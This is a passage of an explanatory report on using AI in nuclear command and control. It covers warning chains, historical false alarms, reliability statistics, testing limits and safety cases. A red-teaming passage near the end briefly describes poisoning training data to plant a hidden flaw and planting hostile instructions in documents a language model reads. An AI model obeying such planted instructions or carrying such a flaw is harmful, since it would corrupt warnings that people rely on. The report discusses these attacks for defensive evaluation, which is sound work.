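# Research priorities for reliable AI in nuclear command and control, and their relation to arms control

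## What nuclear command and control does and where AI enters it

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, which covers who may decide to use them and by what procedure. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment and people through which that authority is exercised, from satellites and radars to radio links, command posts, checklists and duty officers. All nine nuclear-armed states have some version of it. The American version is by far the best documented, so most public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces is in practice about the American system.

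The United States is rebuilding its nuclear command and control system. Many of the system's parts date from the Cold War and run on analogue electronics, and the engineers replacing them must decide how much AI to use, and where. An error by that AI could, in the worst case, help start an unintended nuclear war. Specialists have proposed technical research to make the AI reliable and legal limits to keep it out of certain functions. Both require knowing fairly precisely what the system does.

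American doctrine gives nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) five functions, which the retired Air Force general John Shanahan (2025) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information, including warning of attack. Planning is the writing and revising of plans for nuclear use. Decision-making is the review and consultation that precede an order, and force direction is the carrying out or cancellation of that order. Force management keeps the weapons and crews ready through training, maintenance and logistics. By Shanahan's account, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them. NC3 therefore has no clear boundary, which explains much of the disagreement over how much AI it already contains.

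Nuclear command and control must be designed so that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) gives the official names for these requirements, positive control and negative control. They conflict because a warhead lock that helps prevent unauthorized use can also jam when the order is real. The electronic locks on most American weapons, called permissive action links, deliberately slow the process to give people a last chance to notice that something is wrong.

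### One warning, from sensor to launch

Hays traces a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American system. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust plume within about a minute of ignition. Software does the initial sorting of plumes from background clutter, as it has since the 1970s. Radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere detect the missile later, because it must first climb above their horizon.

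The system requires evidence from both infrared satellites and radar before officers treat an attack as confirmed, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Two sensors that rely on different physics are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can fool an infrared detector but not a radar. The rising moon fooled a new American radar in Greenland in 1960, but it has no exhaust plume for an infrared detector to pick up. The requirement delays confirmation because radar detects missiles later than the satellites do, and Hays acknowledges that satellite evidence alone might be enough to wake the president.

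The duty crew at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado then must state how confident it is that the attack is real. If the warning is not dismissed, a series of telephone conferences begins. The first assesses the threat. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, joined by the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces). Officers follow a script so that nobody forgets a step. Only the president can order a launch. An aide carries the war plans in a briefcase, and codes on a card prove that the person giving the order is the president.

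The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once in case the attack has cut some of them. Very-low-frequency radio reaches submarines underwater. At each weapon, two people must independently confirm the order before they act on it. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but no one can recall a land-based missile after launch.

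Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for missiles from submarines or for attacks within a region. No government has published how that time is divided. The usual estimates are rough, describe a bad case, and come from outsiders, chiefly the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. Blair put NORAD's first assessment at about three minutes. Silo crews need a minute or two after a valid order arrives. Subtracting the time needed for the radars, conference calls and transmission leaves the president perhaps six minutes to decide, which is also the figure Ronald Reagan gave in his memoirs.

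The decision time is this short only if the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, a practice known as launch on warning. The reason for doing so is that missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a president who waits may lose them. Hays distinguishes two alternatives. The president could launch after the first detonations, or wait out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives, which in practice means mainly submarines. American plans contain elements of all three options, and the US government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would follow. Shanahan adds that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks to decide. AI that summarises intelligence or drafts options would influence decisions during that time, long before any satellite detected a missile launch.

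### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, and officers called the radar and satellite crews, who saw no missiles. The alarm ended within minutes, and the response never went beyond the threat assessment conference.

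In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at command posts outside NORAD again showed incoming missiles. The count went from two to a couple of hundred, then kept changing with no pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. Staff noticed that the figures made no sense, and NORAD's own sensors again detected no missiles. A failing chip in a communications device was putting 2s in place of zeros in the missile count. The same fault returned three days later.

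In the third case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had reached a satellite's detectors in a way its designers had not planned for. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had no radar evidence either way, because real missiles would not yet have risen above the horizon. He reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust such a new system.

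In 1979 and 1980, computers produced false alarms while the sensors worked correctly, so officers could check the warnings by telephone. In 1983 the sensor system itself gave the false warning, and the other kind of sensor could not check it in time, so one man had to rely on his own sense of what an attack would look like. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the White House under President Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a stronger safety culture has since made such alarms much less likely, though not impossible, but he gives no figures.

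AI could help with this kind of failure. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes tools that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with a library of known missiles, or spot unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Joint Staff, discusses the risk of using AI in a background paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He accepts that AI might cause a false alarm but thinks the added risk is modest because the present assessment is already semi-automated.

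A model that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment would sit between the sensors and the people, where the faults of 1979 and 1980 occurred. Officers could still check a warning against the separate readings, as their predecessors did, if the system let them see those readings. If they saw only the merged assessment, they could no longer confirm a warning from two independent sources.

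### Rules, learned models and language models

"AI" in this debate can mean different technologies. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which programmers specify in advance how the machine responds to each input. The SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s worked this way, as did the first missile-warning radars, which filtered cluttered returns faster than an unaided operator could. Engineers can read the rules and trace a wrong output to its cause, but they cannot write rules for situations they have not foreseen.

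The most notorious example of nuclear automation is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a Soviet system from the 1980s designed to retaliate after an attack had killed the leadership. Once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch with no further action from the leaders. Published accounts mention sensors to detect signs of nuclear explosions, a check on whether links to the high command still worked, and rockets that would broadcast the launch order in flight. Most accounts also say that a small crew in a bunker still had a role, so Long calls the system semi-automated.

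Long gives a political explanation for why it existed. A state can delegate launch authority to its officers if it trusts them, or rely on a successor if the line of succession is clear. The Soviet Union had neither trusted officers nor a clear succession, so it delegated to an algorithm. Long expects states to be tempted to do this again, possibly with an AI that imitates a dead leader's judgment, which he places at the extreme end of the risk scale.

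In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of writing its rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. A narrow model does one well-defined task. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force. It was meant to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether the object was likely to be a missile, and so reduce the number of false tracks.

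Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then summarise, draft and answer questions on almost any subject. Hardly anyone proposes connecting one to a launch system, but Shanahan worries that they could influence nuclear decisions indirectly. An analyst might use a language model on an ordinary intelligence product that feeds a larger assessment, and people might then use that assessment to choose nuclear options without knowing that a model was involved. Writing in September 2025, he considered the models of the day too brittle and opaque for such work, and he wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. He is even more wary of AI agents, which take actions across networks without waiting for instructions.

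Official American vocabulary has recently become less useful for telling these apart. An executive order of September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. In a Pentagon paper from late 2026, "super intelligence" may therefore mean something as ordinary as a parts-forecasting model.

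### Eight uses and their distance from a launch decision

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research for a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk. The participants sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups: the five doctrinal functions plus research, communications and maintenance. They graded the groups only loosely, placing research towards the safe end and decision support at the dangerous end. The right-hand column below is instead based on where each use falls in the sequence from sensor to launch.

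| Use | What AI would do | Bearing on a launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate nuclear explosions, and the ageing and safety of warheads | Neither touches nor shapes it |
| Situation monitoring | Collect and combine sensor data, including early warning | Shapes it |
| Decision-making | Support conferences; advise the president and other commanders | Touches it directly |
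| Planning | Draft and check operational plans and targeting | Shapes it |
| Communications | Route messages; strengthen or re-route links | Shapes it, by carrying the warning and the order |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment; predict breakdowns | Neither, in normal running |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments | Neither |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier links to fully automated launch | Touches it directly |

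A task in one category can affect another. A maintenance tool that reports a worn bearing has nothing to do with launch decisions, but if the same kind of tool reports during a crisis that a satellite's readings are unreliable, it gives the duty officer a reason to discount a warning. Long counts updating cryptographic keys as a low-risk job for AI agents in force management, but a botched key could stop a genuine order from getting through.

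Decision-making also covers a wide range of possible uses of AI. Long starts with the president's existing aid, the Black Book, a binder of reference material, and imagines changing it one step at a time. The first step puts the same pages on a tablet, and the second adds links to databases. Next, the software guesses what the president is looking for but does not know how to ask for. Finally, it recommends courses of action, with arguments for and against. Each step looks reasonable once the previous one has been accepted, but Long thinks each probably moves further towards the risky end of that range.

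In force direction, the risk also depends on what the AI does. AI that finds a working radio path for an order is fairly harmless. Long's riskier example is AI that detects that a missile has failed at launch, finds another that could cover the same target, and identifies what the switch would leave uncovered. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi imagines a president who approves one broad option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region choose when and how to strike. He is thinking some 30 years ahead, and says the United States has no nuclear delivery systems with that kind of autonomy today.

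### What states are known to use

Experts on the American system disagree on whether it uses AI at all. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Five months later, the participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3.

Much of the disagreement comes from where each side draws the boundary of nuclear command and control. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its first pass over satellite images because there are too many for people to look at. Much American targeting, including nuclear targeting, relies on those images. Long counts this as AI in nuclear planning, while Shanahan would place it in adjacent systems, where he considers the arrival of AI almost certain.

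In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and, as Hays quotes him, saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This was a statement of intent, although Cotton also gave an assurance that people would remain in charge. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, named NC3 modernisation and AI integration among the Pentagon's current efforts when he opened STRATCOM's 2026 symposium, but listing both does not show that the Pentagon plans to combine them.

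Official plans for AI are most concrete in missile warning. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced that it wants AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This is a development plan, and human operators still interpret what the semi-automated early-warning systems detect.

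Outside analysts doubt that the Pentagon gives any of this work high priority. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" there. Some work continues, for instance on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In the 2026 war against Iran, for example, the military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets.

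The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* offers a more alarming reading of the same war. It infers from government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks that the AI behind the Iran strikes is on its way to nuclear missions. The article is mainly about "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy launch and disable the missile before it flies. The inference may turn out right, but contracts and speeches are evidence of interest and don't show that anyone has installed AI for these missions. The two readings are also compatible, because left-of-launch targeting could frighten an adversary into firing early even if NC3 contained no AI.

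Since 2022, official US policy has promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to nuclear employment decisions. Britain and France made similar promises that year. Chris McGuire, who worked on the US policy at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk that when he first suggested such a statement in 2021, Pentagon staff wondered why anyone would want AI to make that decision. He thinks people misremember the policy as a ban on AI in NC3. In his view, AI has to be used throughout the system, including in early warning, and only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

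There is little evidence about how the other nuclear states use AI in command and control. In November 2024, China joined the United States in saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. How either country builds AI into its military is, as Vaddi puts it, a well-kept secret. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe new early-warning satellites and a move towards launch on warning. If the reports are right, China has the same reason as the United States to want faster processing of sensor data, but this is a guess about motive and not evidence of a deployed system.

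Russia inherited Perimeter, and in 2011 the commander of its missile forces told a Russian newspaper that the system was still on duty. It is not publicly known whether anyone has since added machine learning to it. Russia is also developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and McGuire says that the United States has long raised concerns about the risk of accidental use. India, Pakistan and Israel have published almost nothing on AI in nuclear command. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The Soviet Union gave Perimeter roughly the same task, but the North Korean law does not specify whether a machine or a general would carry it out.

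## How reliable such a system must be and how far testing can show it

An engineer who adds AI to any of these functions needs a limit on how often the AI may fail. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), engineers usually set such a limit by identifying the harm to prevent in the larger system, working out how a computer failure could cause it, and calculating how rare that failure must be.

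To illustrate with invented figures, a government might accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that a false missile warning leads to a nuclear launch. Its analysts judge that if satellites and radar both reported an attack that was not happening, the officers and the president would act on the report one time in 100. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that such a confirmed false alarm could occur no more than once in 10,000 years. The one-in-100 figure is uncertain because it is a guess about how frightened people would act with perhaps six minutes to decide. If they would act one time in ten, confirmed false alarms would have to be ten times rarer.

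The limit also depends on the state's forces and war plans, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues against judging AI separately from them. A state that did not plan to launch on warning could wait to find out whether an alarm was false, so changing the war plan may improve safety more than improving the software would.

Reliability requirements must also specify how to measure each kind of failure. False alarms are best counted per year. A missed attack is a failure on demand, meaning that the system does not work when it is needed, as when a reactor's emergency shutdown fails. A radio link that carries orders should be measured by the share of time it is available. A single accuracy score would obscure these differences and the tradeoff in choosing an alarm threshold, since a lower threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. For a language model that drafts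 options, people may not even agree on what counts as a failure.

Even a requirement that the AI be no worse than the equipment it replaces is hard to check. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of an alarm system. Unless the new alarm mimics the old one almost perfectly, the two are hard to compare, because the mix of false and missed alarms changes, along with the display and the training that operators need.

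Other industries do set numerical standards for reliability. The usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, which still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In draft guidance from 1991, British nuclear regulators instead limited the reliability that anyone may assume for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needs better protection than that, its designers must add separate safety mechanisms rather than claim that the software is more reliable.

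### What an alarm is worth

In another illustrative example, an AI system reads infrared satellite data and decides once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, whether an attack is under way. Each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The system detects 99% of real attacks, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 a year.

Multiplying the number of decisions a year by the false-alarm probability gives 0.53 false alarms a year, or about one every two years. Real alarms come to 0.0001 × 0.99, or 0.000099 a year. About one alarm in 5,300 is therefore real. Even though the system raises a false alarm only once in a million decisions, almost all its alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than its errors. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

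Suppose a radar system with the same figures is added, and an alarm counts only when both systems report an attack in the same minute. If their errors are independent, their false-alarm probabilities multiply to one in a trillion per decision, and both systems would detect a real attack about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that the radar system also gives a false alarm in 1% of the cases where the infrared system does.

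| Arrangement | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared system alone | About 2 years | 1 in 5,300 |
| Infrared and radar, independent errors | 1.9 million years | 99.5% |
| Infrared and radar, 1% of infrared false alarms shared | 190 years | 1.8% |

In both of the last two rows, each system raises a false alarm once in a million decisions, so a test of either one alone would give the same excellent result. To keep a joint alarm 99% believable, the shared fraction would have to stay below about two in a million, which is almost complete independence.

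The same 1% sharply lowers the number of false alarms the infrared system can raise while meeting the requirement derived earlier, a confirmed false alarm no more than once in 10,000 years. With an independent radar system, the infrared system could raise 100 false alarms a year and still comply, though crews who heard two a week would soon stop trusting it. With 1% sharing, it could raise only one a century, or about one in 53 million decisions.

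Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. AI can make satellite and radar warnings less independent even if the sensors themselves are unchanged. If both channels use versions of the same underlying model, or models trained on the same simulated attacks, they may have the same blind spot. A faulty update from a shared supplier could also affect both at once. Separate contracts and displays therefore don't guarantee that a buyer has independent safeguards.

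*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* judges that a single AI merging all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training scenario for a real attack. A realistic training tape is designed to contain everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so only someone who looks outside the data can recognise the mistake.

Independent failure is a bad assumption even for ordinary software written by separate teams. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, so when one version fails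 on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two models trained on the same archive of missile launches would presumably tend to fail on the same cases.

The illustrative chance of attack is also doubtful, because nobody can measure it and it changes. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of attack on a particular day rises to 1 in 100. An alarm that day from the infrared system alone would have about an 87% probability of being real, even though the software and its error rate were unchanged. How far to trust an alarm therefore depends heavily on a political judgment about the chance of attack, which no sensor can supply. The false-alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, as both sides move missiles and hold exercises.

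### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the infrared system has made n test decisions without a false alarm. If its true false-alarm probability is p per decision, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons who report operations without a death, traces the argument to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley.

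To show at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million representative trials without a false alarm. At one decision a minute, that takes 5.7 years. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials. To show that the system meets the stricter requirement of one in 53 million, they need 158 million trials without a false alarm, which would take 300 years at the same rate.

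Testing for shared errors is just as slow. To show that the radar system repeats fewer than 1% of the infrared system's false alarms, testers need about 300 of those alarms, none of which the radar system repeats. At one every two years, collecting them takes nearly 600 years. Butler and Finelli give a similar warning about a system in which three program versions vote and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and so overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

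The 95% in the rule of three means that a system with a failure rate of one in a million would pass such a test only 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that the upper bound can backfire when people use it in further calculations as a cautious estimate, and recommends that they state their prior beliefs openly. The warning applies strongly here because errors in either direction are dangerous. An exaggerated false-alarm rate would lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

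Testing remains inadequate even when the calculation includes prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for t₀ hours. The probability that it survives a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch a billion. Any greater confidence after a short test must come mostly from what the observer believed beforehand.

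A good record on past projects does not justify such a belief either. On the same assumptions, a method that has succeeded in all of n earlier projects has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. Ten successes out of ten give a 92% chance of success, which leaves an 8% chance of failure, far more than one in a million.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the common faults appear early, leaving the rare ones hidden. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from the testing of a command and control system, increasing the running time nearly 12-fold lengthened the average interval between failures less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so developers have to re-establish confidence in the system after each one. Retraining a learned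 model changes far more than a typical software fix does, so failure-free running before retraining should not count as evidence that the retrained model is reliable unless the developers can show that it still applies.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate what the aviation standard would require. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years for one failure. The paper also describes an exception that matters for missile warning. Testing can show very low failure rates if a system receives inputs slowly in real use but testers can feed them in quickly.

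A warning system that makes one decision a minute can be tested much faster than it operates. At a tenth of a second per trial, one computer could replay 3 million decisions in three and a half days, and 158 million in six months. Running enough trials is therefore feasible, but making them representative is difficult. Each minute of recorded sky looks much like the one before, so 3 million minutes provide fewer than 3 million independent trials. A rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, like the one in 1983, might occur only a few times in the whole recording.

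Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after 20 years and accepted that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible. In their view, the remaining doubts are whether the simulator is faithful and whether the method for judging its answers is itself correct. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

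Testers have the least evidence about real attacks, because no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack and so no recordings of one exist. Test launches and space launches provide data on real rocket plumes, but they happen one or a few at a time, mostly from known sites. An attacker could launch hundreds of missiles at once, jam the radars, blind the satellites and choose the worst possible moment. If a system detected all of 300 simulated attacks, testers could use the rule of three to claim a detection rate of at least 99%, but only for attacks like the ones they had imagined.

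The historical record is also of little help in estimating the chance of attack. No such attack has occurred in the nearly 70 years since the first test of an intercontinental missile. If each year counts as a trial, the rule of three shows only that the annual chance is below about 4%. Even at 4%, only about one alarm in 14 from the infrared system alone would be real. A single alarm is therefore probably false even if the assumed chance of attack is much too low, at least in ordinary times.

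### Evaluating a system before anyone relies on it

No test can demonstrate the full reliability required, so an evaluation has to limit how much depends on the AI and gather the strongest available evidence for the rest. It begins with a written definition of the use. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable recommended specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. For a warning tool, the definition might read: "marks possible missile plumes for an analyst who also sees the original image, and sends nothing to the threat conference". It should also state how long the analyst has and what the crew does when the tool is off.

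How reliable a system must be depends on how it is used. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists features of lower-risk uses, including time for a person to review the output, a clear standard for judging it, and the ability to isolate the tool if it fails. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. It ranks a model of warhead ageing as less dangerous in operation, though a badly secured one could still leak weapons data.

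The memo recommends testing under a wide range of realistic conditions, using data relevant to the deployment. Its main example is confabulation, in which a generative model presents false content as fact. Public benchmarks measure how often models confabulate on public questions, so they provide little evidence of how models behave on classified intelligence. The relevant data may be highly sensitive, so testers need security clearances and isolated computers. They should also withhold some of the data from the developers, who could otherwise unintentionally tune the model to the test.

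A test set for early warning should include reconstructions of the 1979, 1980 and 1983 alarms, along with space launches, failed sensors and missing data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Results should therefore be broken down by condition, because an average over thousands of clear nights can hide complete failure on one kind of cloudy morning. The test equipment also needs to be physically separate from the live displays, to prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm.

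The best evidence on false alarms would come from running the tool beside the existing system for years, recording the tool's output but keeping it from the people on duty. The testers should publish the number of trials next to each rate, or at least give it to those who must approve the system, because six years without a false alarm is stronger evidence than a month without one. They should report missed detections separately.

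Performance can also decline after approval if the data a model receives in use begins to differ from the data it learned from. Such a distribution shift might follow a new satellite, a new missile type or a boom in commercial launches. Counting false alarms would reveal the decline far too slowly. If the illustrative system's false-alarm rate doubled from one every two years to about one a year, it would take well over a decade to distinguish the change from bad luck. Engineers therefore have to watch for earlier signs, such as near-alarms, changes in the model's confidence scores and growing disagreement with other sensors.

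The Federation of American Scientists memo calls for red-teaming, in which friendly testers play the enemy, under extreme conditions. They might tamper with training data so that the model learns a hidden flaw, plant hostile instructions in a document that a language model will read, or shape a signal to cause an error. The memo also recommends that they observe both the operators and the software during these attacks.

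The statistics of the previous pages do not help against an enemy, who does not choose inputs at random. An input that causes a failure but occurs by chance only once in a billion decisions is practically harmless until someone finds it and sends it deliberately. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by breaking the system, but if it fails, it has shown only that its members did not find one with the time and access they had.

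The roundtable wanted evaluators to assess the whole human-AI team instead of the model alone, and the memo proposes trials with crews who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The main worry is automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence. Evaluators can plant errors and count how many the crew catches. The same crews should also work without the AI for comparison, because an accurate tool can still make its users worse at noticing problems.

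Such trials address the weakest estimate in the opening calculation, the one-in-100 chance that people would act on a confirmed false alarm. By the rule of three, showing that the chance is below 1% takes about 300 realistic false alarms with no wrong response. But crews who go through that many will learn to expect false alarms, and may behave differently when they believe the missiles are real.

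Wargames have the same weakness on a larger scale. They can reveal that an AI summary steers a discussion, or that two commands read the same display differently, but not how likely this is in a real crisis, because the players know the crisis is not real and the designers had to decide how the enemy behaves. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, and says that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He is particularly concerned about small errors that spread from one AI model to another. A simulation can reproduce this spread only if its designers knew the models were connected.

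### Writing the argument for approval

Assurance is the tests, analysis and argument offered to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often organise it as a safety case, a document that breaks one large claim ("this tool will not cause a confirmed false alarm more than once in 10,000 years") into smaller claims and attaches the evidence for each. This makes it easier for critics to see which claims lack evidence.

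The aviation certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, for lack of a trusted method to demonstrate one. It asks instead for good development practice and thorough documentation. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Airliners have since accumulated millions of hours in service. A nuclear warning system can also build up a service record in peacetime, but nobody wants that record to include real attacks.

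Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* for using numbers where possible. British safety practice expects organisations to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and Ashmore argues that an organisation that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce them. He accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case. For nuclear AI, this suggests stating the false-alarm rate with its confidence level and saying plainly which claims have not been quantified.

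Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, which no finite number of tests could do. For a neural network, the property is typically that no change to a particular image smaller than a set amount will alter how the network classifies it. Such a proof could establish that slight sensor noise will not make the network mistake one known image of clouds for a missile. Engineers can prove much more about a short conventional program, for example that it never forwards an alert without a radar report.

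In 2026 nobody can prove that a learned model recognises attacks. Computing power is one obstacle for large models, but a more basic one is that a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Nobody can specify mathematically how every possible attack, and every strange cloud, will look to a satellite. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that any proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. In their 2011 review they praised the progress in verification tools but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

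Proof is more useful for a simple safeguard placed around the AI. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to calculate the benefit for a system with two channels, a complex one that is known to fail sometimes and one so simple that it may contain no faults. The assessor estimates the probability that the simple channel contains a fault and multiplies it by the complex channel's failure rate. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate of the pair, and it doesn't require the usual assumption that two faulty programs fail independently.

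Suppose the AI raises a false alarm once in a million decisions and assessors are 99.9% sure that a simple radar check has no faults. Together, the two would raise at most one false alarm in a billion decisions, or one in about 1,900 years. This is a large gain from modest evidence, but the limit is still about five times too high for the invented requirement. The calculation covers only faults in the check's software. Even a perfect program will pass on a false alarm if the radar detects a real object, as it did with the moon in 1960, or if a training tape feeds both channels.

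In 2026, a safety case for a learned model could therefore support a limited claim that the risk is below a stated level, with stated confidence, under the tested conditions and with a specific independent check and crew. For a language model, the most convincing evidence would usually concern which systems it cannot reach, since a model with no connection to the warning displays cannot make false missile tracks appear on them. It can still mislead an analyst who reads its summary, so the safety case also needs evidence beyond isolation.

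### Withdrawal and changes of use

Those who approve a system should decide in advance what would make them switch it off. Reasonable triggers include an alarm that nobody can explain, a successful attack by the red team, or disagreement with other sensors beyond a set level. The officer on duty needs the authority to respond to these triggers without waiting for the contractor. The crew also has to practise working without the system, because they can switch it off during a crisis only if the older method still works and they remember how to use it.

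Littlewood and Strigini accept that a state may sometimes deploy a system before the evidence meets the requirement. They want the state to say so, and to treat the decision as a political choice about acceptable risk instead of overstating the technical evidence. Setting conditions for withdrawing the system makes that choice easier to reverse.

Approval should also end when the use changes. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable's policy options include firebreaks, barriers that stop a support tool from drifting into more dangerous functions without new review, testing and authorisation. The statistical reason for them is that a reliability figure describes a system in one environment. If the plume-marking tool's score starts to appear in the threat conference, the people who receive it no longer see the original image and have far less time to question the score. Even if the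 model is identical, its six clean years in the earlier use don't establish its reliability in the new one.

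## Technical problems in AI for missile warning

Most missile-warning software still follows written rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes programs that pick out a launch and its trajectory from satellite or radar data and pass the result to people to check. The argument for adding learned models starts from the workload of these operators. According to Space Systems Command, which buys satellites and ground systems for the US Space Force, they track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That leaves five or six real events a month, presumably test flights, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. Operators must dismiss nearly all the rest long before anyone calls a threat conference.

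A classifier would score each of these events using one sensor's data, while a fusion model would combine data from several sensors into a single assessment. NORAD already has a fusion tool called Pathfinder, which draws on more than 300 sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit has issued a new request to contractors for fusion software that issues "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of receiving data. The alerts could go to an analyst or straight into an automated process. The request covers space and missile threats in general, but a model built for nuclear warning would have the same weaknesses. It would have few real examples to learn from, its confidence scores could be misleading, an enemy could deceive it, and analysts would struggle to find out why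 it had raised an alarm.

### Rare events and simulated training data

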